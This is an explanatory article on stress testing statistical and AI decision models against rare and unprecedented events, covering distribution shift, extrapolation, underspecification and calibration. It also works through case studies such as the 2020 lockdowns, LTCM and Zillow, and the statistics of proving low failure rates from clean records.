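# Stress Testing AI Decision Models Against Rare and Unprecedented Events

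## What a stress test of a decision model is

In a stress test of a decision model, testers give the model severe hypothetical conditions, then measure what it decides and the losses those decisions would cause. A decision model is a statistical or AI system that makes or directly shapes decisions. Examples are a bank's system for granting loans and a supermarket's system for ordering stock. These systems rely mostly on past records, so a stress test checks how they would perform when the past is a poor guide.

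Other fields have long used similar tests. *Stress testing of banks* (Dent, Westwood and Segoviano, 2016) compares the banking version with a cardiac test, in which a doctor puts a patient on a treadmill and watches pulse and blood pressure to see how the heart responds to a load it rarely bears in ordinary life.

### The basic terms

An invented example introduces most of the terms. A lender has records of 100,000 personal loans it made between 2012 and 2019. The records show each borrower's income, age and job, and whether the borrower repaid. The lender wants a model that estimates each new applicant's chance of default and approves those whose chance is low enough.

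Its developers fit the model to 80,000 of the records, the training data. They keep back the other 20,000, the held-out data, to test whether the pattern holds for borrowers not used in the fitting. Validation is an independent check that the model is suitable for its intended use. Here, colleagues who did not build the model review its assumptions, data and results before the lender relies on it. A backtest compares what the model would have predicted or done in a past period with what happened. For example, the lender could fit the model to loans made through 2017, use it to score the 2018 applicants, and look up who defaulted.

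The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, defines a model more narrowly. It excludes fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. It also excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and agentic AI (systems that carry out chains of actions on their own), on the grounds that these are new and changing fast. A retailer whose AI agent places orders with suppliers still has a decision model and no less reason to test it.

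Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the training data and the conditions in which the firm uses the model. An ordinary change can cause it. If the lender launches a phone app, for example, its applicants may become younger, with shorter work histories, so the model scores people who differ from those in the training data.

A tail event is a rare outcome, far from the usual range, that does much of the total damage. An insurer that pays £1 million a year in storm claims for nineteen years and £40 million in the twentieth pays £59 million in total, about two thirds of it in a single year. An analyst with data from only the first nineteen years would estimate the annual cost at £1 million, but the average over all twenty is nearly £3 million.

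An unprecedented event is a type of event that does not appear in the available data. For the lender, the 2020 lockdowns were unprecedented because no loan record from 2012 to 2019 shows how borrowers behave when a government closes their workplaces.

Hughes (2021), in *The Futility of Stress Testing for Unprecedented Scenarios*, compares two crises to separate events with a precedent from events without one. The collapse of US subprime mortgages before the 2008 crisis was bigger than any earlier mortgage crisis. But Japan had been through an asset boom and bust, and Los Angeles and Toronto through local housing busts, so an analyst in 2006 could build a reasonable model of large losses. In 2019 nobody could do the same for a pandemic, because the records of 1918 held clues about masks and distancing but very little about what a lockdown does to a modern bank's loans. An event that has happened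 before can still be missing from the developers' data.

### Three questions about a model

A good answer to one of these three questions about a decision model does not settle the next: whether it fits the past, whether it will work if the future resembles the past, and what happens if the future does not.

Fit is the easiest to check. Suppose the lender's model puts the default rate among approved borrowers at 4%, and 4% of the approved borrowers in the training data did default. This match is weak evidence, because a flexible enough model can reproduce every training record and still be useless on anyone else. The lender therefore also checks the held-out data, where the rate is 4.2%, and the backtest on 2018, where it is 4.3%. These results give it decent grounds to expect a rate near 4% next year, provided that next year's applicants and economy are like those of 2012 to 2019. Further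 checks on the same records cannot remove this condition, because every record comes from those eight years.

Ordinary validation checks how well a model fits its data and how it would perform if the future resembled the past. The methods that the Federal Reserve lists include tests on data from outside the development sample or period, back-testing and other comparisons of a model's output with real outcomes, and monitoring for changes in clients or markets once the model is in use. Monitoring can catch a distribution shift only after it has begun, and a loan may take months to go bad. In *Machine learning and AI in model risk management*, an article paid for by a vendor of risk software, Bellini reasonably points out that a firm learns only about past events when it estimates a model's error from historical observations.

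Validation and stress testing overlap somewhat in practice. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) recommends that validators also look for root causes of failure and work out the damage to the business, which is much of what a stress test involves. Sensitivity analysis is somewhere between the two. Grant Thornton's *The dangers of model inaccuracy over time* describes it as a small change to one key variable, whereas a stress test applies several extreme shocks.

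When the future does not resemble the past, the tester has no outcomes to compare with and must supply them. This is what a scenario is for: a consistent description of assumed conditions, turned into values that a model can take as input. Say the lender approves 10,000 loans of £5,000 in a quarter, earns £300 on each after costs, and loses £3,000 on each default. At a default rate of 4% it earns £3 million, loses £1.2 million and keeps £1.8 million. In the scenario, the government closes hotels, restaurants and shops for three months. The applicants' latest payslips date from the month before, so the model's inputs have not changed and it approves the same 10,000 people. If 15% of them then default, the losses come to £4.5 million and the lender is £1.5 million down. The break-even default rate is 10%, since 10,000 × 0.10 × £3,000 is exactly the £3 million it earns. (A tester can also begin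 from that 10% and look for conditions that would bring it about, which makes it a reverse stress test.)

The test has produced two results. The 15% is an assumption, and someone else might have chosen 6% or 30%. The other result, that the model keeps approving people whose workplaces have just closed, is more trustworthy because it is a fact about the model and its data feed that anyone with access can reproduce.

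This affects how much weight to give Hughes's main argument, that stress tests of unprecedented events are of little practical use. He argues that without comparable data, no one can tell a reasonable forecast from a foolish one. He cites his own expectation, early in the pandemic, of high default rates on mortgages and corporate loans, which did not occur. His argument seems right about loss figures, but it is much weaker against the finding about stale payslips, which would hold whatever the true default rate turned out to be. A tester of decision models should probably expect to learn more from how the model behaves than from the estimated losses.

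### One model, one firm, many firms

The lender's test covered a single model. Testers can also stress-test a whole firm or a system of many firms, and these larger tests reveal failures that smaller ones cannot.

A firm usually runs several models. If the lender also has a model that sets credit limits and another that forecasts its cash, and both use the same payslip data, all three go wrong in the same week. The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess model risk in aggregate because models can share data, assumptions or methods, so one fault can affect several of them. To test the models together, the tester adds up their losses and compares the total with the firm's capital. The tester also checks whether staff could cope with switching off all three at once.

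When many firms respond to a shock, their responses add to it. Dent and colleagues describe this feedback loop for banks. Each bank cuts its lending to limit its own losses, which squeezes the economy and makes more borrowers default. A test that holds the rest of the world fixed will miss this effect. In *The future of stress testing*, a speech for the Bank of England, Benjamin describes how the Bank tried to capture such effects in a system-wide exercise completed in 2024. The exercise included firms from several sectors and ran in two rounds, to explore how their combined actions, such as forced sales, could make a shock worse. Decision models add the possibility of herding, in which many models respond to the same signal in the same way at the same time.

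### Exercises with similar names

Many exercises called "stress tests" that involve models or AI do not test a decision model. Readers can tell whether one does from what the testers put under pressure and what they measure.

A bank capital stress test measures capital, the owners' funds that absorb losses. In the typical arrangement, which Judge describes in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the regulator provides a scenario, the bank provides data, and the regulator runs its own model to see how the bank would fare. The model is used to measure the bank, like the blood-pressure cuff in the treadmill test, and the exercise does not try to break it. A pass shows little about the bank beyond its capital. Benjamin points out that Credit Suisse passed many stress tests and still failed, for reasons other than a lack of capital.

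The term "AI stress test" is even more confusing, as recent British usage shows. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). Such tests would cover decision models at the level of the system. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor, replied in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She rejected the committee's charge of a "wait and see" approach, and dealt separately with financial firms' own use of AI and the danger of a sharp fall in the price of AI-related assets.

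Several of the exercises since then concern share prices or cyberattacks. In July the Bank estimated that a hypothetical fall in AI stocks could take up to 2.2 percentage points off UK GDP (LBC, *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns*, 2026). In that exercise a valuation fails, and an investor could lose heavily without using a decision model. The Bank's 2027 test of operational resilience will include threats from advanced AI, but it will examine whether financial firms can cope with sophisticated attacks and the resulting disruption to services (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026).

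Breeden mentions research in which the Bank and foreign counterparts use simulations to study when AI trading agents might herd, which is the closest thing to what the committee wanted. A full exercise may follow. Unnamed sources in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) said AI was one option for the next system-wide test in October 2026, but nobody had decided.

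### Where the practice came from

Engineers were load-testing bridges in Switzerland by 1891. They did it before the opening or during the ceremony, and several bridges in Serbia, Switzerland and France collapsed under the load (TRB, *Primer on Bridge Load Testing*). Engineers still test this way when they are very unsure how a bridge will perform (Bertola, Bhowmick and colleagues, *Bridge load testing for assessment*, 2025). Banks took up the idea in the early 1990s. According to Dent and colleagues, trading desks first replayed past crashes, such as that of 1987, and then added invented ones because crises did not simply repeat. In 1996 regulators required bank-wide tests of market losses from any bank that wanted to use its own models to set its capital for those losses. Tests of loan losses, the larger risk for most banks, lagged well behind. The 2008 crisis was far worse than the scenarios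 banks had been using. In February 2009 US regulators had the 19 largest bank holding companies, each with more than $100 billion in assets, apply a common test (Burr & Forman, *Bank Stress Testing Under The Dodd-Frank Act*, 2013). The regulators published the results for each bank and gave those that fell short six months to raise capital. Regular public tests followed in the United States and Europe, and the Bank of England began its own in 2014.

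A critic writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) argues that supervisory stress tests now give predictable and reassuring results even as the scenarios grow harsher, partly because the institutions involved have reasons to prefer reassurance. A firm testing a model it has already paid for also has a reason to prefer reassuring results.

### The steps of the work

A stress test of a decision model goes roughly in the following order. Testers often return to earlier steps, because a failure found late tends to expose an assumption that nobody had listed.

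1. List the assumptions that can break. The lender's model depends on last month's payslip being a fair description of this month's income, and its developers may never have written that down.
2. Judge the historical evidence. For the question of how borrowers behave in a slump, 100,000 loans from a single stretch of calm years are closer to one observation than to 100,000.
3. Write scenarios, some of them without precedent, and turn them into input values.
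4. Search for failures that the scenarios missed, by simulating large numbers of other conditions.
5. Run the test on the model as the firm really uses it, with its data feeds and its fallback, the simpler rule or manual process that takes over when the firm limits the model or switches it off.
6. Set limits in advance, such as a daily ceiling on approvals or a circuit breaker, a rule that halts or slows activity automatically at a set threshold.
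7. Prepare people to intervene. Somebody has to have the authority to stop the model, and has to have practised doing it.

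## Why models trained on the past fail in new conditions

Most assumptions that break in a crisis fall into a few recurring types, and each type shows up differently in a firm's data. A tester who knows these types can check any decision model for them.

### Changes in inputs and changes in outcomes

Let x stand for what a model receives about a case, such as an applicant's income, age and job, and let y stand for the outcome, such as default. The training data are a sample from the joint distribution of the two, which splits into two factors:

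p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(x) is the mix of cases that arrive, and p(y|x) is the chance of each outcome for a given kind of case. A default model estimates p(y|x). Either factor can change while the other stays the same.

Suppose 80% of the lender's applicants work in offices and default at a rate of 3%, while 20% work in restaurants and default at 8%. The overall rate is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 8% = 4%. If the new phone app attracts more restaurant staff and the mix becomes half and half, the overall rate rises to 5.5%. Only p(x) has changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. The model's estimate for each group is still right, and the lender can correct its forecast by reweighting the groups. Now go back to the original mix and close the restaurants. If 40% of their staff default, the overall rate is 10.4%, just above the lender's break-even rate of 10%. This time p(y|x) has changed,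 which is known as concept drift, and reweighting does not help because the figure for restaurant staff is itself wrong. (Researchers also speak of label shift, in which the share of defaulters changes but defaulters and repayers each look as they did before. By Bayes' rule this usually moves both factors.)

A tester can see covariate shift almost at once. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) examines the periodic tests that credit-risk teams use to check whether applicants' attributes still have the distribution they had when the model was fitted. A model can pass this test and still be badly wrong, because concept drift can leave the inputs unchanged. Concept drift shows up as a gap between predicted and actual defaults within a group. In the review's example, 100 customers with an average default probability of 5% should produce five defaults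 over twelve months. Chance alone will often move that count to three or seven, so a real change in a small loan book could go unnoticed for a year or more.

The pandemic produced both kinds of change. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (2021) examines a model that priced add-on products for an international airline. One of the model's inputs was the number of days between booking and departure. Its distribution changed after March 2020, and monitoring could detect this. The shift in Brazilian credit data was harder to detect. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) reports that the inputs had been drifting from the start of the series, but from February 2020 a larger share of the total shift came from the outcomes. The researchers speculate that relief measures for consumers caused this.

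### Extrapolation

A model also gives an answer for inputs outside the range of its training data, and that answer depends heavily on the type of model. Suppose a lender has records from years when unemployment was between 4% and 8% and the default rate was 1% plus half the unemployment rate, so 5% of borrowers defaulted at 8% unemployment. Unemployment then reaches 15%.

At an unemployment rate of 15%, a fitted line continues upwards and gives 1% + 7.5% = 8.5%. A decision tree divides the training data at a series of thresholds and predicts the average outcome within each final group. All of its thresholds lie below 8%, so unemployment rates of 8% and 15% fall into the same group and the tree predicts 5% for both. Methods that combine hundreds of trees, which are common in credit scoring, also give constant predictions beyond the range of their training data. On the lender's 10,000 loans,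 the tree's prediction implies a profit of £1.5 million and the line's implies £450,000. Held-out data cannot show which is better, because the two agree closely between 4% and 8%.

Both models may be wrong in either direction. Neither has an input for emergency support payments, which can push defaults down even as unemployment rises sharply. This is roughly what happened in the United States. In *How to Stress Test for Extremely Unexpected Scenarios*, Gil (2021) notes that unemployment rose fourfold, compared with about 2.5 times in earlier precedents, and that credit losses could have been much worse without government intervention. Gil, who runs a company that sells scenario tools, adds that a loss model based only on unemployment would have been the wrong model anyway, because it relied on historical correlations.

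A tester can easily detect the tree model's flat output by varying the unemployment rate from 0% to 20%, holding everything else fixed and plotting the results. No plot will show that support payments are missing, because the model has no input for them that a tester could vary, so someone has to think of them.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The line and the tree belong to different families, but models from the same family can also diverge in new conditions, even if they differ only by chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out results. The data do not determine which of these models the developers get, and the models can behave very differently once conditions change.

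The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. In the standard model, an infected person passes the disease on at a rate β and stays infectious for D days. Infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day and fit the first weeks equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the ten-day illness, and under 5% with the two-day illness. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of β and D that fit the early data equally well but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The pair the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting point.

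They then trained 50 image classifiers that were identical except for the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values. On the normal test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the normal test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated images.

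These experiments are six years old and mostly concern images and text, but the check they suggest is still useful and is easy to run on a credit model. The tester retrains the model ten or twenty times with different random seeds and runs every version on the stressed inputs. If the versions approve nearly the same applicants, the data at least determine the answer. If they disagree, the decisions of the version in use depend partly on its seed. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because twenty versions of the same tree method would all stop responding to unemployment above 8%.

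### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Most models attach a probability to each answer, but far from the training data, a probability near 0% or 100% may reflect only the model's formula. Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, adds up the inputs into a score s and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). Let s = −5 + 0.05 × d, where d is the borrower's debt as a percentage of income. At d = 40, the score is −3 and the default probability is 4.7%. If the borrower's income falls to a fifth of its previous level, d becomes 200, the score becomes 5 and the probability becomes 99.3%. The training data may contain nobody with a ratio above 60%, in which case no records support this near-certainty. The actual risk could be much lower, for example if the borrower is a waiter whose restaurant will reopen in a month.

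When outcomes are available, the tester checks calibration by comparing the stated probabilities with how often the event occurred. D'Amour and colleagues studied ten retinal-scan models that differed only in their random seed. Two that they compared were about equally well calibrated on the camera types in their training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a new type. When there are no outcomes yet, the tester can at least count how many training records are near the new case.

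A loan example in Ankura's *Stress-Testing AI Models* is more relevant to lenders but has a flaw. The consultancy trained a default model on loans from 2007 to 2018, then tested it on synthetic data with lower incomes and higher debts to imitate the pandemic. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, fell from 0.718 to 0.677. The share of borrowers flagged as likely defaulters who did default fell from 53% to 40%, and Ankura concluded that the model had become overconfident. Ankura says the synthetic data included higher default rates, but its published counts add up to 38,583 defaults in both runs. It seems to have made the inputs worse and left the outcomes unchanged, which would make almost any model overstate the risk. The test unintentionally imitates, reasonably well, a crisis in which government support prevents additional defaults.

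### Correlations that change in a crisis

A firm with many loans or investments relies on them not all losing money at once. Suppose a fund holds 20 positions, and the profit or loss on each has a standard deviation of £1 million. If the positions are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √20, or about £4.5 million. If the correlation between every pair rises to 0.8, the standard deviation of the total rises to √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.8) = £18 million, about four times as much, even though the standard deviation of each position is unchanged.

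Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its partners, failed in 1998 when markets stopped behaving as they had in its historical data. The fund bet that price gaps between similar securities would narrow, and it spread these bets over many countries and markets. The bets were largely unrelated in the historical data, so the portfolio looked safe enough for the fund to borrow roughly $25 for each dollar of its own. In August, Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on its domestic debt. Investors around the world sold risky or hard-to-trade assets and bought the safest government bonds, so the gaps widened nearly everywhere at once. The fund lost more than $4 billion within months, and in September fourteen banks and brokers put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse. Nearly all of the bets had depended on investors' willingness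 to hold securities that are hard to sell, which was difficult to see in data from calm years.

A tester can recompute the correlations using only the worst weeks on record, though there may be very few. A cruder method is to set every correlation to 0.8 or 0.9 and see whether the firm survives. Similarly, Gil says of the subprime crisis that a scenario with more closely correlated defaults would have turned top-rated mortgage securities into junk.

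### A model that changes its own market

Historical records of house sales come from a market in which no one was using the model to bid. Once a firm begins to act on the model's output, its bids become part of the market.

In 2018 the American property website Zillow launched Zillow Offers, which bought houses directly from their owners to resell within months and used an algorithm to help set its offers. Suppose a model values 100 houses, each worth $300,000, and overestimates half of them by $20,000 and underestimates the rest by the same amount. Its average error is zero, and a backtest against past sales will show this. But owners know what their houses are worth and accept only the $320,000 offers, so the firm buys 50 houses and overpays by $1 million in total. A large buyer may also push up prices in a neighbourhood, and those prices then become part of the data used to set its next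 offers.

Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff, after writing down the value of its houses by about $304 million in one quarter. The company blamed the unpredictability of house prices. Seller selection probably contributed too, since owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, but outsiders can't easily tell how much. A firm can check for this problem by looking at whether its pricing errors are larger on accepted offers than on all offers, or whether its own purchases make up a growing share of its recent data.

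### What COVID-19 did to models in use

In an August 2020 Bank of England survey, about 35% of banks reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models (Bank of England, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, 2021). That is about nine of the 26 banks surveyed, which together held around 88% of UK bank assets. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) gives the probable cause as large movements in the economy, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (lenders letting borrowers postpone payments). Banks had to recalibrate their traditional models for the same reason, so the problem was not limited to machine learning.

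The survey shows that the problem was common but gives little indication of how bad it was, because banks could describe an effect only as small or large and nobody measured errors or losses. At the time of the survey, five months into the pandemic, borrowers with postponed payments had not had the chance to default, so a bank could not yet have known whether its credit models were wrong. Policy had also changed what a default would cost. The government guaranteed Bounce Back Loans to businesses in full, and lenders made them without assessing the borrower's creditworthiness. Even so, half the banks said machine learning and data science had become more important to them, and none said they had become less important.

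### Large pretrained models

Developers have since built large models for tables and time series, each pretrained once on an enormous collection of datasets. A firm can then supply its own records and get predictions without fitting a model. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are mixed on whether such varied training data protects these models when conditions change.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading models for tables, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 shifts. Accuracy changes ranged from a gain of 9.4 percentage points to a loss of 83.5, with a loss of only 2.8 points on credit-default data. Seven of the shifts reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 points, the paper's threshold for a harmful loss. The developers trained both models on millions of synthetic tables in which the example records and the new cases always came from the same source, so the assumption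 of no shift is built in.

In the same experiments, an alarm based on the probability a model assigned to its top answer went off at least 96% of the time on six of the seven harmful shifts, so confidence often did change when accuracy fell. However, the alarm also went off every time on two of the harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues' detector was better at separating harmful shifts from harmless ones, but it still raised false alarms nearly every time on one bank's marketing data. They prove that no detector of this type can be perfect, because the harm depends on whether the new cases fall where the model makes mistakes, and nobody can tell that without knowing the outcomes.

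Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, report smaller effects. AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 across nine pretrained models and three datasets. The unshifted test for one dataset, on home-equity credit, had only 278 borrowers, so small differences there could be due to chance. The paper is also inconsistent about whether every model did worse under every shift or a few improved slightly. Its claim that pretraining gives no special protection looks reasonable, but little data supports it.

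*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) corrupted the input data of 21 time-series forecasting models. Mild faults, such as a brief shock, raised the typical error by at most 18%. A simulated change of regime with missing data raised it by about 87,000% for TimesFM, a pretrained model that was second best on clean data, but by only 9% for an older type of neural network. These results are better evidence of how models handle a broken data feed than of how they would handle a crisis, because the test changed only the history that each model received and scored the forecasts against the original future. A model that responded to the new regime was therefore marked wrong, while one that hardly reacted to its inputs did well.

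Real upheavals have produced milder results. In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) tested three pretrained models on New Zealand's economic growth from 1999 to 2024. Overall, the models matched or beat classical methods. Both lost accuracy during rapid shocks, but the pretrained models recovered sooner. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares forecasts of price swings for 50 assets before and after March 2020. The models' ranking stayed largely the same, but their errors differed more afterwards.

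### Models that held up

Some models degrade little in new conditions, and a few improve. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested two pretrained forecasters on nine shifts in road traffic, such as from weekdays to weekends. In seven of the nine, the error stayed the same or fell, partly because off-peak traffic is easier to predict. The models also subtract the recent average from each series and divide by its recent spread before forecasting, then reverse both steps. If all readings double, the forecast doubles too, and the relative error does not change. This adjustment does not correct for a change in the pattern within the day, which may be why the error rose by up to 29% on one set of weekends. Those weekends were the smallest shift in their dataset by the usual statistical distance between old and new readings, so a tester who ranked shifts by the size of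 the input change would have checked them last.

A credit model may still rank borrowers by risk correctly when its predicted default rates are wrong. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) compares a deep-learning model with a conventional credit score through the 2007–2009 recession. The credit score got worse at ranking borrowers, while the model's ranking performance stayed stable, even though defaults at the height of the recession were somewhat higher than it predicted. A lender that approves the safest 10,000 applicants mainly needs an accurate ranking, but one that approves everyone with a default probability below 5% also needs accurate probabilities.

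A new situation can even make the task easier. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) reports that a hospital model that predicted a bacterial infection did slightly better during the pandemic than before it, perhaps because stricter precautions left a larger share of easier-to-identify cases. Frequent retraining may help too. In *Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025), models retrained on a rolling six-month window beat a traditional credit-rating model in 2020–2022. This result is more encouraging for bond prices, which arrive every day, than for loans that take a year to go bad.

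There is fairly good evidence that more varied training data helps. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image model that had first been trained on a far bigger collection of pictures. It scored 55.5% on the pixelated images, against 19.7% for the smaller model, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the data and how much from the model's size. Results still varied much more between seeds on the pixelated images than on the normal test. The content of the data matters more than the amount. Experiments in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) suggest that a pretrained forecaster's accuracy on a new series depends strongly on how closely its pretraining data resemble that series. If the lender bought loan records from a country where unemployment had reached 15%, its decision tree would no longer have to repeat the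 value for 8%. But unless that country had also paid its unemployed workers emergency support, the new value could still be far too high.

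## How much a clean historical record proves

A decision model with no recorded failures may be safe, or it may not have run long enough for a rare failure to appear. The longer the clean record, the lower the failure rate a firm can reasonably claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose a retailer's ordering model has placed n orders without a disastrous error, such as ordering a thousand times the stock that a shop needs. Let p be the chance of such an error on each order, and assume that p stays constant and that the orders are independent. The chance of n clean orders in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

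(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 clean orders, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.3%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the retailer needs about 30,000 clean orders. The confidence level is 95%, so if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record this long would occur less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability would also depend on what the retailer had reason to believe beforehand.

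A retailer that places a million orders a year and has shown that its disaster rate is below 1 in 10,000 could still have up to 100 disasters a year. One disaster in the record raises the bound on the rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of orders, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 then takes about 47,000 orders. Strictly speaking, retraining the model also restarts the count, because the earlier orders tested a different model.

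The retailer may care more about the next orders than about p. Suppose it initially treated every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. By Bayes' rule, after n clean orders the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). So 30,000 clean orders give about even odds of another 30,000 clean orders, and only a 1 in 11 chance of another 300,000. A retailer could claim better odds from the same record only if it had good reasons to trust the model from the start.

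### Records from one calm period

Decisions a model makes at the same time are rarely independent. Suppose the 30,000 orders came from 300 days of 100 orders each. A broken stock feed would spoil many of a day's orders at once, so a clean day is much weaker evidence than 100 independent successes. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the orders are worth about 2,750 independent ones and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. This correction is only a rough guide for very rare failures. The tester also has to assume a value for ρ, because they can't estimate it from a record with no failures.

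The problem is worse for the lender with 100,000 loans from 2012 to 2019. If only a slump can cause the failure it fears, each year is a single trial. Eight years without a slump put the 95% upper bound on the annual chance of one at 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%, so the lender cannot rule out a slump every three or four years. (The shortcut 3/n is inaccurate for so small an n and would give 37.5%.) Ten times as many loans from the same years would leave the bound at 31%. To show that slumps begin in fewer than one year in 20, the lender would need 59 years without one, but loans from the 1960s are poor evidence about borrowers today.

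The lender can use national unemployment records to estimate how often slumps occur, but those records contain none of its model's decisions. Backtests and simulations can add trials, though each has its own problems.

### Results on safety-critical systems

Engineers who build controls for aircraft and nuclear plants need far lower failure rates than a retailer does. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test such software. Its example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. Running a single copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought developers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

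Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which are meant to reduce the testing needed. Programmers fix each fault as they find it, and the model extrapolates the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. All these figures assume a constant chance of failure per input, and Butler and Finelli note that a changing rate would make the problem even harder.

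Butler and Finelli discuss an exception for systems that can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. A credit model can likewise score years' worth of applicants in minutes, but Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also establish whether each answer was right. A new loan may take a year or more to go bad, and the lender's loans with known outcomes all come from the same calm years.

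Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a wider range of evidence, including models of a system's structure and informal arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these with test results supports a stronger claim than any one alone, but the claim still falls well short of the dependability that some critical systems require. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they wrote the paper in response to requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest reliability.

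Most firms can accept far more frequent errors than aircraft makers can. A lender that tolerates one clerical error in 10,000 decisions can test whether its model meets that limit within weeks. But it would want a failure that could bankrupt it to happen less than once in a century. Eight years of records is too short to show that, much as a few years of flight tests is too short to show that an aircraft is safe enough.

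### The miles needed for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applies the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers.

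A perfect record is the easiest case. If deaths occur, testers need enough of them to estimate a rate. Estimating the rate to within 20% of its true value takes (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to show that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

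| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To match the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover 22 million miles a year and take about 500 years to reach 11 billion. They treated the death rate for human drivers as exact and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. They considered their totals optimistic because uncertainty about that rate would increase the distance needed. They also used the average for all American roads and vehicles, and weighted every mile equally.

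Young (2020) reached a very different answer in *Automated Driving System Safety*. He concluded that a few million miles would typically be enough, although Sweden, where fatal crashes are already very rare, would need 1.9 billion. His criterion, based on the "Vision Zero" goal of eliminating road deaths, must be a different test, because five million miles without a death leave an upper bound of 60 deaths per 100 million miles, 55 times the American rate.

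The assumption about the fleet is now badly out of date. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, lists mileages for five areas that add up to 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 170.7 million miles in four of those areas by the end of 2025. Waymo added about 92 million miles in those four areas over the next six months, four times what the imagined fleet would drive in a year.

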